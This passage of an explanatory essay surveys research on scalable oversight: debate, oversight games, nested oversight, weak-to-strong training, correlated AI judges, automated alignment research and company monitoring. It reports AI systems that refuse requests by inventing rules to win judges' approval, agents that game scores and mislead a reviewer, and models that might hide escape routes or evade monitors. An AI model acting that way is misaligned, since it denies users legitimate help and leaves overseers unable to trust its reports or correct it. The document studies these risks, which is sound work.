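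Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difference in difficulty. A model that can already solve most of the problems has little to gain from better mathematics and relatively more to gain from persuasion. They think this is also why Wells and colleagues had to make their model artificially weak by limiting its reasoning.

Wells and colleagues partly blame the rule that gave the critic the last word. That can't be the whole explanation, since the critic also had the last word in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment and the judge stayed reliable. Nobody has yet changed these features one at a time. Wells and colleagues also did only one run of each kind, so some of what they saw could be chance.

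### Tasks without an answer key

Both teams used mathematics because they could look up the answers, but developers would need debate most for work such as open-ended research, where the answers aren't known.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a small judge and measuring progress with a more powerful AI judge that is kept out of the training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the stronger judge's scores could be misleading. The researchers trained models to satisfy small judges, then had a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, score the results. When the small judges reasoned before giving a score, the trained models also scored very well with the stronger judge. But the models had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a rule that the request supposedly broke, and then declare the refusal appropriate.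 In a creative writing test judged by another AI model, a small model trained this way won about 90 percent of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A convincing test would therefore need human experts with plenty of time. Researchers could choose a task that specialists can assess properly in a few days but a weak judge can't, such as reviewing the evidence on a medical treatment. They would train one model alone and another with a critic. They would set the word limits and the length of training in advance, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers couldn't measure accuracy and adjust these settings to improve it. Specialists who didn't know which model had written which review would then assess samples from the beginning, middle and end of training.

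Debate would pass if specialists' ratings of its answers rose and stayed high to the end, while their ratings of the lone model's answers fell even as its reward kept rising. This result would have to hold in several fields, with critics free to write as much as they needed. If the specialists' ratings also fell under debate while the judge's approval kept rising, the critic would have failed to prevent reward hacking on the kind of work where people most need its help.

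A cheaper version of the test would use forecasting. Models could train on questions about future events, with the judge rewarding the best-argued forecasts, and researchers could score them after the events happened.

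## How oversight changes as the capability gap grows

When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the solver learned to fool it sooner, but a critic still helped. They compared only two judges, both fairly close to the solver in ability, while the dispute about superintelligence concerns much wider gaps. If people can control only what is less intelligent than they are, oversight should fail at about the point where a system overtakes its overseer. If oversight instead weakens gradually, a somewhat less capable overseer would still catch many faults, and people might have some warning before oversight failed.

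Some of the evidence already points to gradual weakening. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who scored lower than a model still improved on its answers by questioning it. The method of Yin and colleagues, in which specialists only rule out wrong answers, also costs more as the number of possible answers grows. With *K* possible answers and a system whose accuracy is *A*, an estimate based on such verdicts needs

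1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*

times as many of them as it would need known answers. For a system that is right 70 percent of the time, that is about 12 times as many with ten possible answers and 141 times as many with a hundred. This kind of supervision becomes steadily more expensive, but there is no point at which it suddenly stops working.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with capability by treating it as a game between two AI models. One plays the overseer, and the other tries to get past it. Up to 14 language models played each game in both roles.

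Engels and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a system invented for ranking chess players. If *d* is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's, divided by 400, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10*ᵈ*).

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind should win about 24 percent of games, and one 400 points behind about 9 percent.

This formula describes a smooth decline, so fitting it to the results cannot reveal a sudden collapse in oversight. The game results are better evidence. In a game called Backdoor Code, even the most capable opponents won only slightly more than 50 percent of the time against the least capable overseers. That is hard to explain if oversight fails as soon as the system is more capable than its overseer, although opponents also lost many of these games by failing at their own part of the task.

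Each model had one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general capability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general capability in three stages. Below some level, the model wouldn't really be able to play, and small gains in capability wouldn't change its rating. Above that level, its rating would rise in a straight line as capability increased. Eventually it would play as well as the game allows, and further gains wouldn't raise its rating.

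They tested this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21, so a child who knows this strategy and goes first will beat even a superintelligence. The models' ratings roughly followed the three stages, levelling off once the models had found the winning strategy. Ideally, an overseer would face a more capable system only in games like this, where being smarter gives no advantage over a player who already knows the winning strategy.

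The four oversight games were debate, Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames. The table shows how general capability affected each side and gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against an opponent 400 points more capable.

| Game | More capable overseers | More capable opponents | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Did better | Did about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Did better | Did better, but gained less than overseers | 13.5% |
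| Backdoor Code | Did slightly better | Did much better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Did better | Did about the same | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, and the judge's 51.7 percent is barely better than that. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so a 10 percent success rate takes some skill, but it is far too low to count as control.

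The effect of capability on debate is more encouraging than the final figure. More capable judges did better, while the debaters' capability hardly mattered, presumably because strong debaters faced strong opponents. If this held for much stronger debaters, a judge's success would depend on her own ability and very little on the capability gap. But the debates used only 20 questions from each of four collections, and in one collection the judge's capability made little difference either.

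In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from extra capability than overseers did, as pessimists would expect. However, the more capable opponents won more often because more of their attempts worked, and the attempts that worked were no harder to catch. Engels and colleagues conclude that people should look for oversight tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra capability than the opponent does.

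### Crossing the gap in smaller steps

People might be better at overseeing a much more capable system if they work in stages. In nested oversight, they start with a model they trust and use it to check one that is slightly more capable. If the second model passes, it becomes the trusted model and checks a third, and so on until they reach the system they wanted to oversee. The success rates in the table already reflect the best number of steps for each game.

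An example with invented numbers shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, so the overseer wins about 91 percent of the time. Each extra point of general capability is worth one point in the game to either side. The final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and every step has to succeed.

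In a single step, the system's extra capability cancels the overseer's advantage, so the chance of success is 50 percent. With two steps, each overseer faces an opponent only 200 points more capable, which leaves it a 200-point advantage and a 76 percent chance of success. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58 percent.

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Advantage left to the overseer | Success at each step | Success at every step |
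|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

Going from one step to two raises the chance of success at each step by 26 percentage points, which more than makes up for having to succeed twice. But however small the steps are, an overseer can't do better than the 91 percent it manages against an equal. Each further step therefore brings a smaller gain and adds another chance to fail.

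With an 800-point gap, oversight in a single step would succeed 9 percent of the time. The best plan would use four steps and succeed 33 percent of the time, so wider gaps call for more steps and still lead to more failures. If the overseer had no advantage over an equally capable system, extra steps would only lower the success rate. It would cross the 400-point gap 9 percent of the time in one step and 6 percent in two.

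In the real games, capability didn't help both sides equally. Overseers gained more from it than their opponents did in debate, Mafia and Wargames, so the best number of oversight steps kept growing with the capability gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps fail independently. If the two steps in the example always failed together, the overall success rate would be 76 percent instead of 58, and if they never failed together, it would be 52 percent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors grow or shrink.

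A flaw in the first model could also make later checks less reliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents trained on systematically flawed human supervision will make mistakes in their research that human reviewers are unlikely to catch. If people trusted such an agent to check the next model, it might approve a model with the same flaw.

Developers would also need to repeat the process whenever they built a more capable system. If it failed 5 percent of the time, and any failure meant losing control for good, the chance that people were still in control after 14 systems would be just under half. Engels and colleagues compare this kind of risk with the American standard for nuclear reactors, which allows less than one chance in 10,000 of core damage each year, and the failure rates in all of their games are far above that.

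### Training on a weaker model's answers

Nested oversight depends on the trusted model catching faults. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI's Superalignment team, tested an approach that might work even when the overseer misses many of them. The team trained strong models on the flawed answers of weaker ones to see whether the strong models would become more accurate than their supervisors.

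A strong model may avoid some of the mistakes of the weaker supervisor that trains it. It has already learned a great deal from its training text, so the supervisor may only have to show it which task people want it to do. Similarly, a French woman who learns how to do a French grammar exercise from an English schoolboy's answer key may get right what the boy got wrong, because she already speaks French and needs the key only to see what the exercise is about.

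The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor answer new questions, and train a strong model, the student, on those answers.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The share of the gap that the student recovers is

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

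Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2 percent of the time, the students 82.5 percent, and the strong models trained on correct answers 86.3 percent. The students therefore recovered 3.3 of the 7.1 percentage points between the supervisors and the strong models trained on correct answers, or about 46 percent of the gap.

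Burns and colleagues had found much the same across a far wider capability gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80 percent when they added an extra term to the training. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this term as reinforcing the strong model's confidence in its own predictions. But strong models with weak supervisors did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The reward predictor does this job in ordinary training, so this was the task closest to real oversight. Burns and colleagues took the result as evidence that training on human feedback will scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

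### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The main objection is that a strong model may learn to imitate its supervisor, mistakes included. If the French woman realises that her marks depend on matching the boy's key, she has a reason to learn his mistakes too. Burns and colleagues raised this objection themselves and suspected that their experiments understated how likely imitation will be. GPT-4 may have had no existing representation of the errors a much smaller model makes. A superhuman model will probably represent human thinking very well, including errors of judgment, so it could easily learn to predict people's verdicts instead of the truth.

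They also pointed out that GPT-4's training text contained many examples of people doing the same kinds of task well, so its good answers were fairly easy to draw out. A superintelligence's knowledge might go beyond anything in human writing and be harder to draw out with human labels.

Another difference is that people supervising a superintelligence would start out behind it, while the "weak" supervisors in Goel and colleagues' study started out ahead of their students. The supervisors had already trained on the tasks, and the strong models averaged only 75.1 percent accuracy before their own training.

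Later work has made the objection more precise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes theoretical results in which a student surpasses its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several things that might prevent the student from fitting them, such as stopping training early. It also cites large experiments in which adding examples labelled by the weaker model eventually eliminated the benefit, even when the capability gap was large. Developers who try to make up for weak supervision by collecting more of it could therefore make the problem worse.

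The benefit can also disappear when the supervisor has to judge unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image models on 19 kinds of corrupted picture, and for 11 of them the student was less accurate than its supervisor. A superintelligence's work would likewise be unfamiliar to the people judging it.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic's Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of Claude agents look for new training methods. Two small Qwen models served as supervisor and student, and their task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days.

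The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the answers still guided their search. Nobody could give them those scores on questions that people can't answer. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the method added half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge properly and don't think the method has reached a fundamental limit.

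### Models that share the same mistakes

A weaker supervisor can also teach a stronger student something the student doesn't know. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that strong models got wrong even after training on correct answers, but that the weaker supervisors got right. When the strong models were students of these supervisors instead, they got 42 percent of the questions right. Students also gained more from supervisors whose mistakes were less like their own, though this link was much weaker after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy.

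This advantage may shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones overlapped more in their mistakes. They compared each model only with those from other developers and adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree more often anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, along with greater overlap between models from the same developer.

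AI judges also favoured models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On one set of questions, each of these three was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. If two judges were each wrong on 8 percent of questions and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 0.6 percent. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5 percent, so when one was wrong, the other usually would be too.

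Hossain and colleagues estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. The correlation between the three leading models was 0.56, so the panel was worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 judges. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because if the key is wrong, every good judge will seem to make the same error.

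The members of a large panel can also all fail at once more often than such averages suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3 percent. A standard calculation based on the average overlap between pairs of models predicted only 0.11 percent. An overseer who relied on all 15 would have seen no disagreement to warn her about those questions.

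In nested oversight, a small capability gap at each step gives the overseer a better chance, but two models close in capability are more likely to miss the same things. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised that to 3.8.

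A less capable overseer may therefore notice something that an equal would miss, but it will also make many more mistakes. On one set of questions, the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. On a set about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent compared with 68.0.

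### From today's gaps to a superintelligence

The general ratings of the models in Engels and colleagues' experiments ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. The success rates at 400 points therefore depend on extending straight lines beyond the data. By the Elo formula, a 274-point lead means that Chatbot Arena's voters would prefer the best model's answer to the worst model's about 83 percent of the time. Nobody knows how far ahead a superintelligence would be on this scale, and the votes might not measure its lead, since people can't reliably choose between two answers when they understand neither.

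The lines might also bend if either side reached a limit. If opponents reached the limit of what a game allows, as in counting to 21, overseers could catch up with them, and a wider capability gap would do no further harm. If overseers reached their own limit first, they would fall further behind with each new model. Researchers can't tell from the results of early 2025 models which will happen in a given task. They could learn more by running the same games with the far more capable models of 2026 and comparing the results with the old lines.

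The opponents in these experiments could win only in ways the researchers had provided for, and they tried to deceive the overseer because they were instructed to. A superintelligence might win in a way nobody had thought to include, such as persuading a company to drop the check. Even an accurate success rate from the experiments would then be a poor measure of the real risk.

The experiments suggest that an overseer slightly less capable than a system can still catch some of its faults, so oversight doesn't end as soon as the system overtakes the overseer. How quickly oversight weakens after that varies widely by task, and people have some choice over the tasks. But they can't raise their own ability each time a new model comes out. Even in nested oversight, a person has to decide whether to trust the first model, which becomes harder for that person to check as it becomes more capable.

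## Whether a capable system can help with its own control

Many researchers hope that AI can help people decide which AI systems to trust. They would use it for alignment research, the study of how to give AI systems the aims their developers intend and how to confirm that the systems have those aims. AI models already write code and plot results for alignment researchers. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines systems that could do all of the research, from thinking up ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*), he said that whether people can safely automate this research is "basically the key question for solving alignment".

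The plan starts much like that of OpenAI's Superalignment team, with an AI agent about as good at alignment research as the best human researchers. Carlsmith calls this agent an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* People and the agent would then work out how to align a somewhat more capable agent, and write an assessment of whether it was safe. If the assessment made a convincing case that it was, the new agent would help align the next one.

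### The charge of circularity

This looks circular, like Good's hope that the machine would tell people how to keep it under control. The objection has three steps:

1. Either developers know how to make an AI researcher trustworthy or they don't.
2. If they do, they have already solved the problem and hardly need its help.
3. If they don't, they can't rely on its help.

*Resources for Chapter 11*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions the chapter takes up. Their argument that good behaviour doesn't reveal a system's aims also applies to an AI assigned to solve that problem. Bad aims would do more damage in that job than in most others, because people would use the AI's work to judge every later system.

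But the objection depends on trustworthiness being one problem with one solution. A company might know how to make a human-level AI researcher reliable without knowing how to do the same for a superintelligence. People also get good work from others they don't trust if they can check it.

Checking is easiest when the work is an experiment. If an AI agent claims that a new training method makes models less deceptive, a team can apply the method and measure the result. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this kind of research than about conceptual work. In conceptual work, an agent might argue that a model with certain aims would still accept correction after becoming far more intelligent than people. Nobody can safely test this in advance, so people would have to judge the argument or find reasons to trust the process that produced it.

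People can also misjudge research when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, describes three ways the plan could fail. The agent could sabotage the research. People could fail to find a way to align the next system, but they would at least know they had failed. The paper is mainly about the third possibility, that the research looks convincing but contains critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

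Basing a safety assessment on several studies may not prevent this, because an agent that designed them all could have made the same mistaken assumption in each.

Developers could instead use a helper less capable than the system it studies. It would be easier to check and could do less harm if its aims were bad. This works if some level of ability is high enough for useful alignment research but too low to make the helper dangerous. Carlsmith thinks people "have a real shot" at automating the research safely, though he sees many ways to fail. If the hardest problems need an agent that can also outwit its overseers, no safe level of ability will be enough to solve them. A method that works on a weaker system may also fail on a stronger one.

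The remaining reply is that developers can extend trust in small steps, as in nested oversight. But a good track record on small tasks may not show how a system would behave when more is at stake. In a 2025 post on its alignment blog, Anthropic pointed out that early automated researchers would take on "the first load-bearing autonomous alignment projects", and said that developers should therefore soon address the danger of models that interfere with safety measures or hide what they can do. Because these projects would be the first of their kind, nobody will have a record of how the models behave on work of that importance.

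The steps may not stay small either. One reader argued in a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that developers can measure progress in capability by objective results, such as revenue, and can try again when they fail, but must rely solely on fallible human judgement to assess whether a system is aligned. If AI speeds up research most where feedback is clearest, each new system could be further ahead of alignment research than the one before.

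### Anthropic's automated researchers

The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows what AI agents can do when success is easy to measure. It covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already had tests for, including deception, reward hacking, seeking power, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief.

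For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents used the scores and each other's findings to plan their next attempts. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or to train on the tests.

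Each kind of behaviour had three to five tests with a top score of 1. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model went from 0.60 to 0.80, the agent had closed half the gap to 1.00. Chen and colleagues then combined the shares for the different tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. Shares of 80, 50 and 20 percent give 43 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 50. If any test showed no improvement, the whole score was zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test. They also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

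The agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on an extra test hidden from the agents. Selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the behaviour in nearly all audits in which another AI system tried to provoke it over one to five turns of conversation. But when agents had only one test to improve on, the results didn't carry over to others.

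Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents and the humans worked under very different conditions.

| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours |
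| Feedback | A score after each attempt | None |
| Number of methods | About 150 for each behaviour | About four for each behaviour |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent | $150 per person |

The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. But they couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results. In another comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 30 groups of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 other groups choose their own direction. The two sets of groups did about equally well.

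### Could the scores mislead?

Picking the best of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose every method, human or AI, truly closes 40 percent of the gap, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of three points. The best of 150 AI scores would be about 48 percent on average, and the best of four human scores about 43. The agents would seem to win by five points even though their methods were no better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It casts less doubt on the claim that the methods work at all, because they also worked on the extra test and in the audits.

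Chen and colleagues found that agents tried to raise their scores by cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan (some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating). Of the cheating attempts, only resubmissions got near the top of the rankings, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

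That 2.4 percent includes only detected cheating. The agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cases all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring.

A more basic limit is that people had already defined success by naming the ten behaviours, building tests for them and checking that the tests worked. The agents then mostly adapted published methods. On sycophancy, for example, 98 percent of their attempts used versions of the same technique. People cannot search this way for remedies to dangerous behaviours they have not yet thought to test for. Some problems may also appear only in tasks that last for days, and an agent would need far longer to try 150 remedies for those.

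Another part of the study was closer to the staged plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's audit score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. So a weaker model can do useful work on a stronger one. But the two models were very close in capability, and the early version had already received some training in good behaviour. Sonnet 5 had also used the same audits to refine its data, so the final score is weaker evidence than a result on a test it hadn't used.

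### When people lose track of the work

Even if the research is sound, people may stop understanding it. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that as AI does more of the research, people may struggle to monitor or direct it and could lose practical control over how AI develops (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin and two colleagues, argues that the amount of AI-written work will overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

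Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. They also cite experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new tool understood the tool less well and saved little time on average.

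A study of public software projects from 224 organisations, including many AI developers, examined whether reviewers are keeping up. Between early 2024 and the spring of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 percent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their earlier level for code with no sign of AI use, and to 36 percent for code with signs of it.

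The amount of code nearly tripled while comments per line fell by more than half, which works out to at least as many comments as before. This calculation is rough because the figures cover different groups, but it suggests that reviewers were spreading the same effort over more code. Fewer comments per line may also mean that the code had fewer faults or was more repetitive. These were public projects, so the companies' private research may differ.

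Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in a doctoral oral exam. Each important part would need at least one person who understood how it works and why the team built it that way. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood the research. Repeated failures would bring heavier penalties.

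The auditors could learn a lot from a small sample. If a share *f* of the work would fail and they examine *n* pieces at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*.

| Share of work that nobody understands | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a case | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

If people at a company had lost track of a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would almost certainly reveal it. If they had lost track of only 5 percent, the same audits would find a case about 58 percent of the time. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general decline in understanding, but could easily miss the one badly understood experiment that matters most.

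No company has tried these audits yet. They also wouldn't require the people responsible to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, which nobody can yet do reliably. A team could therefore understand every line of its training code and still be wrong about the model's aims.

### Oversight that companies already use

Bodkin and colleagues state that no frontier AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. This may be too strong, depending on what counts as a scalable oversight protocol.

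Companies use AI to monitor AI. After the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI expanded a system in which small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

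Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that before late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to monitor other models' reasoning and spot attempted misuse. Anthropic had also built agents that audit new models, though these agents had many limitations.

In these cases, AI helps people supervise systems they couldn't watch unaided, so they count against the statement if "scalable oversight" is meant broadly. But OpenAI's investigators look for things such as data theft and unauthorised access, and don't judge whether difficult research is correct. The statement still seems right about methods such as debate, which are meant to reward correct answers during training.

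OpenAI also uses its most capable models to test their own confinement. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that teams of these models try to escape from closed training environments, reach the internet, or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. This is useful because the testers are as capable as the systems they are testing. But a model that wanted to escape could find a gap and not report it.

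Developers could partly guard against this by planting gaps and counting how many the models report. If the models report 19 out of 20, they probably report most real gaps too, unless they can recognise the planted ones. A human security team working separately would be a better check, although it would miss the gaps that only a more capable attacker could find.

### Safety cases

Monitoring can catch bad behaviour once a model is running, but developers also have to decide whether to train it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

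OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be hard, because models change unexpectedly as they become more capable.

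The guidelines ask developers to show how they will train the model to behave well, contain it, and monitor it. They cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under one rule, automated graders that reward a model shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, the model might learn to write reasoning that earns a higher reward, which would make that reasoning less useful to people checking it for signs of cheating.

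*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI wants people to review a safety case. A colleague first writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to answer it. Senior managers then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the evidence, and the company must be ready to stop the run if someone finds a new problem that undermines the argument.

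The dissenting report serves much the same purpose as the critic in debate, and shared errors could weaken it in the same way if both sides relied on one AI model to analyse the evidence. A manager's veto helps only if the manager can tell that something is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues warn of an assessment that is compelling but mistaken, which a manager would have no reason to veto.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process, but it said it still couldn't "fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during training, so it trains its frontier models without live access to the internet. It has also become faster at stopping them. According to IThome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a new control room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and the pause after the 20 September incident lasted 11 days. But OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor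 as they have become more capable, so people may be less likely to know when to give the order.

### Limits on the capability gap

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations.

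OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, goes further. It says that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", so there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. This concedes a good deal to Hinton's side, since it treats the capability gap as a danger even when the machine's aims are good. The proposal also assumes that people can still choose how wide the gap becomes.

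The proposal doesn't say what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure the abilities that matter most for control, such as deceiving an overseer. Two models could predict text equally well but differ in how easily people can monitor them. If AI systems both build the new monitoring tools and produce the evidence that the tools work, the charge of circularity applies to the milestone too.

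Other companies would have to accept the same limits, and people would be strongly tempted to let the most capable systems make the decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, opposes handing the future over to AI but expects strong pressure to do so once superintelligence exists. He thinks all the known alternatives would look even worse at that point, and that developers who merely promise to keep people in charge haven't explained how.
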